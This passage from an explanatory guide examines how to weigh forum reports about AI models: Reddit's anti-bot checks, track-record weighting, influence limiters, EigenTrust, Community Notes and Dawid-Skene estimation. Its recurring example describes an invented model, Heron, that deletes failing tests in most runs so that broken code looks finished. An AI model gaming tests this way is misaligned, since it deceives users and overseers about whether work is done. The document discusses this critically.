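Reddit announced another approach on 25 March 2026, the same month its competitor Digg shut down after failing to control bots. On 31 March, an "[App]" label began appearing on the profiles of accounts that use automation in permitted ways, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). The announcement also introduced the human check mentioned earlier. PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human* explains that signals such as posting speed can trigger this check.

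Because the check doesn't depend on account age, it can catch an old account that a program has taken over and let an honest newcomer post without waiting. For Heron's programmer, this is a clear improvement on an age limit.

Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) quotes the announcement by Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, who wrote that Reddit wants to confirm that an account belongs to a human being without finding out which one. This is a weaker guarantee than the one-per-person pseudonym that Friedman and Resnick proposed, because the same person could still have several accounts. Someone who runs 20 accounts by hand, slowly enough to look normal, might never be asked to verify them.

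### The Contributor Quality Score

Reddit also has a hidden rating for every account, the Contributor Quality Score, which moderators can use instead of karma and age limits. McConnaughey's *Understanding Reddit's Contributor Quality Score (CQS)* describes its five tiers, from "lowest" to "highest". Reddit bases the tier on the account's past behaviour, network and location signals, and security steps such as verifying an email address. McConnaughey, whose company sells scheduling software to people who promote things on Reddit, suspects that karma and age count too, but Reddit doesn't publish the formula.

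The extra signals could help detect resold accounts. If an account that has always logged in from Ohio starts logging in alongside 40 others from one IP address in another country, its network signals show a change that its age doesn't. A careful buyer can hide this by routing each account through a different home internet connection, which PPC Land says spam operators already do.

Reddit tested the score in 2023 and offered it to all moderators that September. McConnaughey writes that, according to Reddit, moderators' reversals of their automatic filter's decisions fell by 43 percentage points when the filter used the score instead of karma and age limits. If that refers to the share of decisions reversed, moderators in the test must have reversed at least 43% of decisions under the old limits, since the share couldn't fall below zero. That suggests the limits were catching a lot of innocent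 people.

The 43 points come second-hand from someone who sells a related product, but a post by a Reddit employee supports the general direction. *Introducing the Reputation Filter, plus insights from our safety research* (enthusiastic-potato, 2024) describes a filter that builds on the score. According to the post, moderators reverse the filter's removals less often than those made by karma and age limits, but it doesn't give the size of the difference. Reddit has an interest in praising its own tools, and moderators can reverse only the mistakes they notice. A low reversal rate also doesn't show how much spam got through.

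McConnaughey adds that daily removals fell by 40% in the forums that tested the score. This could mean that the filter stopped removing innocent posts, that the filter missed more spam, or that spammers gave up.

Ordinary readers can't use the score, because Reddit keeps it private even from the account's owner. This should make it harder to game, since a seller can't easily advertise "highest tier" accounts. However, some subreddits offer to tell users their tier through an automatic reply. McConnaughey can't say how accurate these replies are, but if they are accurate, a seller could test each account before selling it.

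Reddit now wants forums to rely less on account-age limits. In August 2026 it described age and karma thresholds as "invisible barriers" for new users, according to Social Media Today. That month it announced Rules Hub, which uses language models to enforce each forum's rules. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Rules Hub and related tools will eventually replace the enforcement part of Automod, the program many forums use to apply their account-age limits.

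### Genuine posters who are wrong

All of these measures screen for spam. A moderator who restores a comment that a filter removed has decided that it belongs in the forum, but she hasn't tested whether Heron is better at debugging, and usually couldn't.

Suppose honest reports about Heron are right 70% of the time, whatever the account's age, and every fake one counts as wrong. Then 630 of the 1,000 reports in the earlier example, or 63%, are right. The age test raises this to 64.6% if most fake accounts are old, and to 69% if few of them are. Even a perfect test for fakes could raise it only to 70%, because the remaining errors come from honest people who tried too few tasks, expected too much or didn't notice a mistake.

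Account age could still indicate accuracy if people with older accounts judged models better, but there seems to be no evidence of this for AI models. Someone who has compared several models every week since 2023 has a useful baseline, even if their account is only three months old. A ten-year-old account may belong to someone who has mostly posted about other subjects and has only just tried a chatbot.

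## Better ways to weight sources and reports

Karma and account age don't show whether an account's owner has been right about AI models before. Reddit's Contributor Quality Score and Vijeh's shuffling test are meant to detect suspicious accounts, not to measure accuracy. Researchers in other fields, such as file sharing and fact-checking, have found ways to estimate whose judgement deserves weight. Hardly anyone seems to have tried these methods on forum posts about models, but readers can apply some of the ideas with just a notebook.

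### Track records

To score a source, a reader collects its past claims about models, keeps those that later evidence settled, and works out the share p that were right. Suppose she then wants to know whether the imaginary Heron is better than its rival, Wren, and thinks at first that either is equally likely. By Bayes' rule, a source that is right with probability p multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by p/(1 − p). Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying, so she can give each source a weight of

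ln(p/(1 − p))

and add up the weights on each side. A source that is right 90% of the time gets 2.20 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first counts about 5.4 times as much. If one 90% source prefers Heron and five 60% sources prefer Wren, there is still a 54% chance that Heron is better. A sixth 60% source would lower that to 44%. A source that is right half the time gets no weight at all.

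The formula assumes sources make their mistakes independently. If the five Wren supporters all took their opinion from the same launch review, they count as one source, and the chance that Heron is better rises to 86%.

A bigger problem is that very few claims are ever settled. Five of the disputes in earlier sections ended with fairly firm answers, over about 20 months: those about Reflection 70B, Llama 4, GPT-4o's flattery and the two sets of Claude faults. Few people took a public position on all five. Even ten settled claims leave a lot of doubt. If a source got nine out of ten right, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 60% to 98%, so that source may deserve no more weight than the 60% sources. A source that got five out of five right would get infinite weight. A common fix is to add one imaginary right claim and one imaginary wrong one, which gives an accuracy of 6/7 and a weight of 1.79.

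The settled claims are also an unrepresentative sample. Someone who joined all 20 waves of complaints in the earlier example would have a perfect record on the four that the company confirmed, although only a quarter of her complaints were justified. Someone who says every new flagship model beats the last one will also usually be right, but her reports won't help readers judge a particular model.

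### Capping a newcomer's influence

A dishonest source can also build up a good record on purpose and then spend it on one profitable lie. Paul Resnick, who co-wrote the earlier model of cheap pseudonyms, worked with Rahul Sami on a method that limits the damage. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, call it the influence limiter. They designed it for systems that predict how much a particular person will like a film or a book, but the item could equally be an AI model:

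1. As each report about Heron arrives, the system updates its prediction of how useful the reader will find Heron, and records how far that report moved the prediction.
2. Once the reader has tried Heron and rated it, the system checks whether each report moved the prediction towards her rating or away from it.
3. Accounts gain credit for reducing the error and lose credit for increasing it.
4. The system limits each account's next report so that the most harm it could do is no greater than the credit the account has earned, plus a small starting allowance of c/n.

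Here n is the number of fake accounts the designer wants to withstand, and c is the most total damage she will accept from them. Each account can only ever do c/n of net harm, so n accounts can do at most c. With c = 1 and n = 100, each new account starts with an allowance of 0.01. Someone who uses 100 fake accounts to praise Heron can therefore add at most one unit of error across all the models those accounts ever rate.

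Honest newcomers also lose some influence at first, but they can gain it quickly. In the best case, a useful report earns as much credit as it put at risk, so the allowance doubles each time, from 0.01 to 0.02 to 0.04, and passes 1 after seven useful reports. Withstanding 200 fake accounts instead of 100 would require only one more useful report from an honest newcomer. This is roughly why the information lost from each honest rater grows only with the logarithm of n/c.

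Resnick and Sami also proved that every method with this kind of guarantee must lose information at about the same rate in the worst case. A well-informed newcomer looks much like a lucky guesser until they have rated quite a few items. A system that could withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts would therefore have to ignore everybody, which would make it useless. So a site that uses such a limit still needs to require money or effort to create an account.

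The limiter deals with bought accounts better than karma does. The buyer of an old Reddit account gets whatever standing its former owner earned, even if it came from posts unrelated to AI models. Under the limiter, the former owner must have earned that standing by helping this particular reader predict which models she would like, and the buyer can undo only that much help plus c/n. However, the guarantee covers the total over many models, so it is little help to a reader who signs a year's contract because of one successful lie, even if the account's earlier advice was good.

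The method also counts only the immediate effect of a report. An attacker may be able to post something that makes the system interpret later honest reports incorrectly, and the honest raters would then get the blame. The system learns only when the reader tries a model and rates it, which most people do a few times a year. A site could speed up the learning by treating a group of similar readers as one person. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* offers some reassurance about such grouping, since it describes a protocol whose guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes, as beginners and expert programmers probably do.

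The programmer who opens her first account because Heron deleted her tests would have almost no influence. Other systems treat newcomers similarly. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes one called Sporas, which gives newcomers the lowest possible reputation so that nobody gains by starting over under a new name.

### Trust passed from person to person

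Most readers don't recognize most posters, but they may trust someone who does. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) turns this idea into a calculation for file-sharing networks, where people downloaded files from strangers and many files were fake.

Each user i first scores every other user j by subtracting bad downloads from good ones, which gives s_ij. The system sets negative scores to zero and divides by the total:

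c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0)

Everybody therefore has exactly one unit of trust to hand out, and a fake account can't simply give its friends a million points. The system then calculates everyone's overall trust t_j by repeating this step until the numbers settle:

new t_j = (1 − a) × Σ_i c_ij t_i + a × p_j

A user's trust is the trust that others place in them, weighted by how much those others are trusted. The last term gives a fixed share of trust, a, to a few starting accounts that the operators already have reason to trust, and p_j is account j's part of that share. This is like following recommendations from one account to the next, with a probability a at each step of returning to an account known to be reliable. Google's PageRank ranks web pages in a similar way.

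The starting accounts are essential. Suppose Carla and Dev are honest and trust each other, while Fay and Gus are fake accounts that trust only each other. Carla is the starting account and a is 0.2. The table gives the share of all trust that ends up with the two fakes, with and without a starting account:

| | No starting account | Carla as starting account |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fakes trust each other | 50% | 0% |
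| Dev also gives Fay a tenth of his trust | 100% | 15% |

Without a starting account, any trust that reaches the fakes stays with them, so one small mistake by Dev eventually gives them all the trust. With Carla as the starting account, the same mistake gives them 15%, which is still too much, because Fay and Gus pass the trust back and forth before it leaves them.

The researchers' larger simulations gave similar results. When 40% of users were malicious and colluded, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Most of that 10% came from honest users, who sometimes shared fake files by mistake.

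In the most effective attack, some malicious accounts provided only good files, earned trust and passed it to accomplices who provided only fakes. For about 500 good uploads, the attackers got about 5,000 fake downloads, roughly twice as many as when each account mixed good files with bad. The forum equivalent would be a helpful reviewer who writes accurate reports all year and recommends a few accounts that are paid to post. New accounts are the other weak point. The simulated system sent 10% of downloads to users with no trust so that newcomers had a chance, and an attacker could flood that group with thousands of new accounts. Kamvar and colleagues proposed making accounts harder to create, for example by requiring users to solve a puzzle that computers can't, but that is less of an obstacle now than it was in 2003.

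Upvotes on Reddit are a poor substitute for the trust scores, because people upvote jokes and opinions they already hold. A reader can apply the idea by hand by starting with two or three testers whose work she has checked and giving some weight to the people they rely on. If one of those testers depends on early access from Heron's maker, the resulting bias will spread to everyone else she trusts.

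In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) apply EigenTrust to model evaluation by having AI models rate each other. They wanted to measure traits such as kindness, which have no answer key. To test the method on questions with right answers, they asked 15 models to judge each other's answers to 448 graduate-level science questions without showing them the key. The resulting ranking was 12 swaps of neighbouring models away from the true one, out of a possible 105. That is impressive, although a plain average of the judgements might have done nearly as well.

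EigenBench assumes that a model that does better is also a better judge. This is plausible for science questions, since a model that knows the answer can recognise it. Chang and colleagues admit that it may not hold for some traits, such as plain speaking. EigenBench starts with equal trust in every model, so it lacks the protection against collusion that Carla provided in the example. If one lab entered five models that favoured each other's answers, they could raise each other's scores.

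### Agreement between people who usually disagree

A site can look for agreement between people who usually disagree, instead of choosing whom to trust. X does this in Community Notes, where contributors write short notes to correct or explain misleading posts. Other contributors rate the notes, and X publishes a note if enough people with different points of view find it helpful. Meta similarly looks for "helpful" ratings from contributors who have disagreed in the past, according to *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), a request for advice that it sent to its Oversight Board.

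Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the original method, which they developed at Twitter, as X was then called. The system needs no information about anyone's politics, because it infers viewpoints from how people have rated other notes. It predicts user u's rating of note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, i_u is the user's leniency, f_u is the user's viewpoint and f_n is the note's slant. The product f_u × f_n is positive if the slant matches the user's viewpoint and negative if it doesn't. The term i_n is the note's helpfulness that viewpoint and leniency can't explain. The system chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times heavier on i_n than on the slant, so the system attributes a note's popularity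 to its slant wherever possible. A note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 to count as helpful.

Suppose a forum has 80 Heron fans and 20 Wren fans. One comment calls Heron a genius, and 90% of the Heron fans and 10% of the Wren fans rate it helpful, which is 74% of everyone. Another explains how to reproduce a bug, and 70% of each group rates it helpful. The first comment would win an ordinary vote. If we ignore the penalties and set the two groups' viewpoints at +1 and −1, the first comment has a slant of 0.4 and a slant-free rating of 0.5. The bug report has no slant and a rating of 0.7, so it ranks first.

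There is reasonable evidence that this works for political posts. In a survey, people who saw notes chosen this way were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by a simple supermajority vote, the figure was 22%. But the researchers used this survey to pick the best of eight ranking methods, so the 41% may be partly due to luck, as with the best of 27 versions of Heron. In a new survey, the figure was 26%, though that survey also included notes too weak for X to publish.

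Community Notes also keeps a track record for each contributor. According to its *Contributor helpfulness scores*, X counts a person's ratings in the final round only if they have made at least ten and have a score of at least 0.66, which normally means that two thirds of their eligible ratings matched the eventual result. Only ratings made before the result was public are eligible, so nobody can build a good record by copying old results. Track records for AI commentators should likewise count only judgments made before the result is public.

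Scoring people by whether they match the eventual result gives them an incentive to conform. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened after September 2022, when Community Notes began using such scores to decide which contributors could write notes. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who were active before and after the change, the correlation between their viewpoint and their ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The researchers think that people in the minority began to rate as they expected the majority to. Elon Musk also bought Twitter that October, so the new scores may not explain the whole change. A forum that scored AI reviewers by agreement with popular opinion would create the same incentive.

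### Fans of rival models

Fans of rival models might be able to replace the political opponents, since the method doesn't require politics. If loyalty to a model explains most of the disagreement in a forum, the system will find that division by itself. But it might instead find a division between programmers and novelists, or between people who like AI and people who dislike it. There are also more than two big labs, so a single scale from "pro-Heron" to "pro-Wren" may describe the disagreement badly. And the system needs people from both sides to rate the same comments, which they seldom do if each model's fans have their own subreddit.

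Rivals can also make the same mistakes. Heron fans and Wren fans may both prefer confident answers, or both upvote a plausible bug report that neither group has tried to reproduce. Their agreement removes bias caused by loyalty, but not these errors.

Fake accounts could exploit the method too, because the system treats a new contributor as neutral until it has enough of her ratings to estimate her viewpoint, and neutral support can help a note considerably. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out this weakness in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*. They also object that the standard method, after adjusting for viewpoint, gives every rater the same influence over the estimate of a note's quality. Their version replaces i_n with ρ_u × i_n, where ρ_u measures how closely user u's ratings follow the quality estimated from everyone's ratings. Someone who rates at random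 gets a ρ_u near zero and has little influence.

On 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, this version needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard method's accuracy on heavily rated notes. In simulated attacks, coordinated raters moved its results much less. The real notes had no answer key, so "accuracy" here means closeness to the result that many more ratings would produce.

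Alimohammadi and colleagues prefer to give more weight to people whose ratings are predictable once the system has accounted for their viewpoint, even if they disagree with the majority. Goyal and colleagues warn against equating consistency with quality, because a partisan can be very consistent. Their objection seems stronger for AI forums, since someone whose job is to praise Heron would be very predictable.

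Readers can apply the basic idea without software by giving more weight to people who speak against their usual side. A complaint about Heron from someone who has praised it for a year is better evidence than the same complaint from a Wren fan. A rival could fake such a complaint, but it would first have to praise Heron for a year or buy an account with that history.

### Accuracy from overlapping judgements

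In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates how accurate several raters are without an answer key. It needs many items, with several people judging each one. For instance, seven users might each say whether each of 100 advertised features of Heron works:

1. Take the majority's answer on each feature as provisionally true.
2. Compare each user's answers with the provisional truth, and count how often she says "works" when a feature works and when it doesn't.
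3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to the users who now seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the results stop changing.

The output is the probability that each feature works and a table of each user's typical errors, called a confusion matrix. The matrix is more informative than a single accuracy figure. Suppose a fan says "works" about 95% of the features that work and 90% of those that don't. Her praise multiplies the odds that a feature works by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so it is very weak evidence. Her complaints are more useful. She complains about 10% of broken features and 5% of working ones, so a complaint doubles the odds that a feature is broken.

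The method assumes that people's errors are independent, so colluding raters can defeat it. Suppose three of the seven users work for one seller and always give the same false answer, while the other four are honest and each right 70% of the time. The majority is correct only when all four honest users are right, or on 24% of features. The colluding users match the majority on the other 76%, while each honest user matches it on only 54% of all features.

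With the log-odds weights from earlier, the three fakes now have a combined weight of 3.5, compared with 0.6 for the four honest users. In the next round, the fakes outvote the honest users on every feature, so they appear to be right every time. The honest users appear to be right only 30% of the time, so the method starts to treat their answers as evidence for the opposite. The minority now decides every result, and collecting more features won't help.

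Testing ten of the features independently could defeat the collusion, because the fake reporters would be wrong about all ten. But if they can guess which features will be tested, they can tell the truth about those and lie about the rest.

Researchers now use such methods mainly on AI judges, language models that grade other models' answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid and Skene's method when models often disagree or when one seems consistently biased. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) mentions later versions that also estimate how hard each item is. In November, *AGORA* (2026) introduced a method that gives reliable judges more weight and also uses what their scores on one quality reveal about another. On 100 randomly chosen panels of judges, its results followed human ratings more closely than the standard alternatives did. Dawid and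 Skene's method needed several times as many items to reach the same accuracy.

AI judges can have the same problem as colluding raters, even without coordinating. If they all score long answers higher, their agreement makes them look reliable. *AGORA* acknowledges that its results inherit any bias all the judges share, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) gives much the same warning about its method for estimating judges' reliability.

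Forum reports rarely overlap enough for Dawid and Skene's method, because each user tries different tasks. Arena's contests don't overlap either, since each has only one voter. But Arena already screens for suspicious users, and one way to do that is to compare a voter's choices with everyone else's. Suppose honest voters choose the model Heron in 60% of its contests. Only about one honest voter in 27,000 would choose it in 20 straight contests, so an account that does so looks suspicious.

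A careful attacker could choose to vote for Heron only 16 times out of 20, which about 5% of honest voters would match or exceed by chance. An honest voter would have chosen Heron 12 times on average, so the attacker adds four votes instead of eight. The defence doesn't stop the attack, but the attacker needs roughly twice as many votes to have the same effect.

### Weighting the report itself

All these methods need a history, and most posters have none that a reader can use. The alternative is to ask how much of the report anyone could check. A good report includes:

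- The exact model and settings. The faults in Claude Code in 2026 depended on the effort setting and on whether people used the product or the API, so "Claude got worse" was true for some users and false for others.
- The whole prompt and the whole answer. An excerpt can hide the instruction that caused the problem.
- A fault that repeats, with the number of attempts. One failure may be bad luck, while nine failures in ten new sessions are hard to explain that way.
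- A stated comparison. "Better" is more useful if the writer gave the same prompt to a named rival, the same number of times.
- Declared interests, such as a job at a lab, early access, free credits or shares.

The first four matter most because they work even if nobody knows who wrote the report. If an anonymous account posts a prompt that makes Heron delete a user's tests, readers can run the prompt and see the same result, even if the poster works for Wren's maker. Anthropic credited specific, reproducible examples with helping it fix Claude Code, and it didn't need to know anyone's karma to use them.

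The author's motives still affect which faults she looks for. If Heron fails on 2% of ordinary prompts, someone who tries 100 of them has an 87% chance of finding at least one failure, and can then truthfully post the worst. Reproducing a fault proves that it exists, but doesn't show how often an ordinary user will meet it. Declared interests help readers allow for this selection, but dishonest authors may not declare theirs.

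Detail alone proves little, because a language model can write a convincing log in seconds, including version numbers and an invented error message. If readers rewarded long technical reports without testing them, sellers would supply longer ones. A detailed report deserves extra weight only after the reader, or someone she trusts, has reproduced its results. Replies saying "same here" are not enough, since they may come from the same seller.

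Checking reports also favours complaints over praise. A user can easily publish a short prompt that breaks a model, but can't publish a private database that a model repaired. A lab can also train its model to pass a famous prompt, so the prompt is a better test if readers change a few details before running it. Some real faults are too rare to reproduce reliably. When 0.8% of Claude requests were misrouted, someone who tried 20 separate requests would have had only about a 15% chance of seeing the fault, so failing to reproduce a fault is weak evidence that the report was false.

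### Five reports about Heron

Suppose a programmer wants a model that can repair a large program while she does something else, and is choosing between Heron and Wren. She finds five reports, all invented here:

| Report | Karma | Account age | What it claims | What she can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85,000 | 4 years | Heron is miles ahead of Wren | Nothing |
| B | 21,000 | 6 years | Heron doubled our team's speed | Nothing |
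| C | 3,000 | 13 years | Heron has been useless since last week, so go back to Wren | A cropped screenshot without the prompt |
| D | 900 | 9 years | On 20 of my own tasks, Heron won 11 and Wren won 9 | Model versions and settings, but not the tasks |
| E | 6 | 3 days | When a test fails, Heron deletes the test in 9 of 10 runs, and Wren never does in 10 | Versions, settings, prompt, full logs and a small public program to run it on |

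The author of E adds that she works for a company whose product uses Wren.

If the programmer sorts by karma and reads the top two, she gets A and B and chooses Heron. If she sorts by account age, she gets C and D. One recommends Wren and the other found almost no difference, so she probably leans towards Wren, mainly because of a vague complaint. Either way she never reaches E. A forum that required 100 karma or a 30-day-old account would have blocked E.

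If she sorts the reports by what she can check, E comes first and D second. E comes from a new account with an obvious interest in the result, so suppose she gives it only a 1% chance of being true. She runs the prompt five times, which takes a few minutes, and Heron deletes the test four times. If E is accurate, the chance of exactly four deletions is about 33%. If Heron deletes tests only 5% of the time, the chance is about 0.003%. The result is therefore about 11,000 times more likely if E is true, which raises her estimate from 1% to about 99%, so her initial doubt about the author makes almost no difference.

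She still doesn't know that Wren is the better model. D's result is consistent with two models of similar quality, but 20 tasks are too few to rule out a fairly large difference, and she has to take the author's word for the result. E concerns one habit, in a small program that a competitor chose. But she plans to leave the model unsupervised, and a model that deletes failing tests can make a broken program look finished. Her best choice for now is probably Wren, or Heron without permission to change the test files. If the decision matters enough, she can run her own blind test and include some tasks with failing tests.
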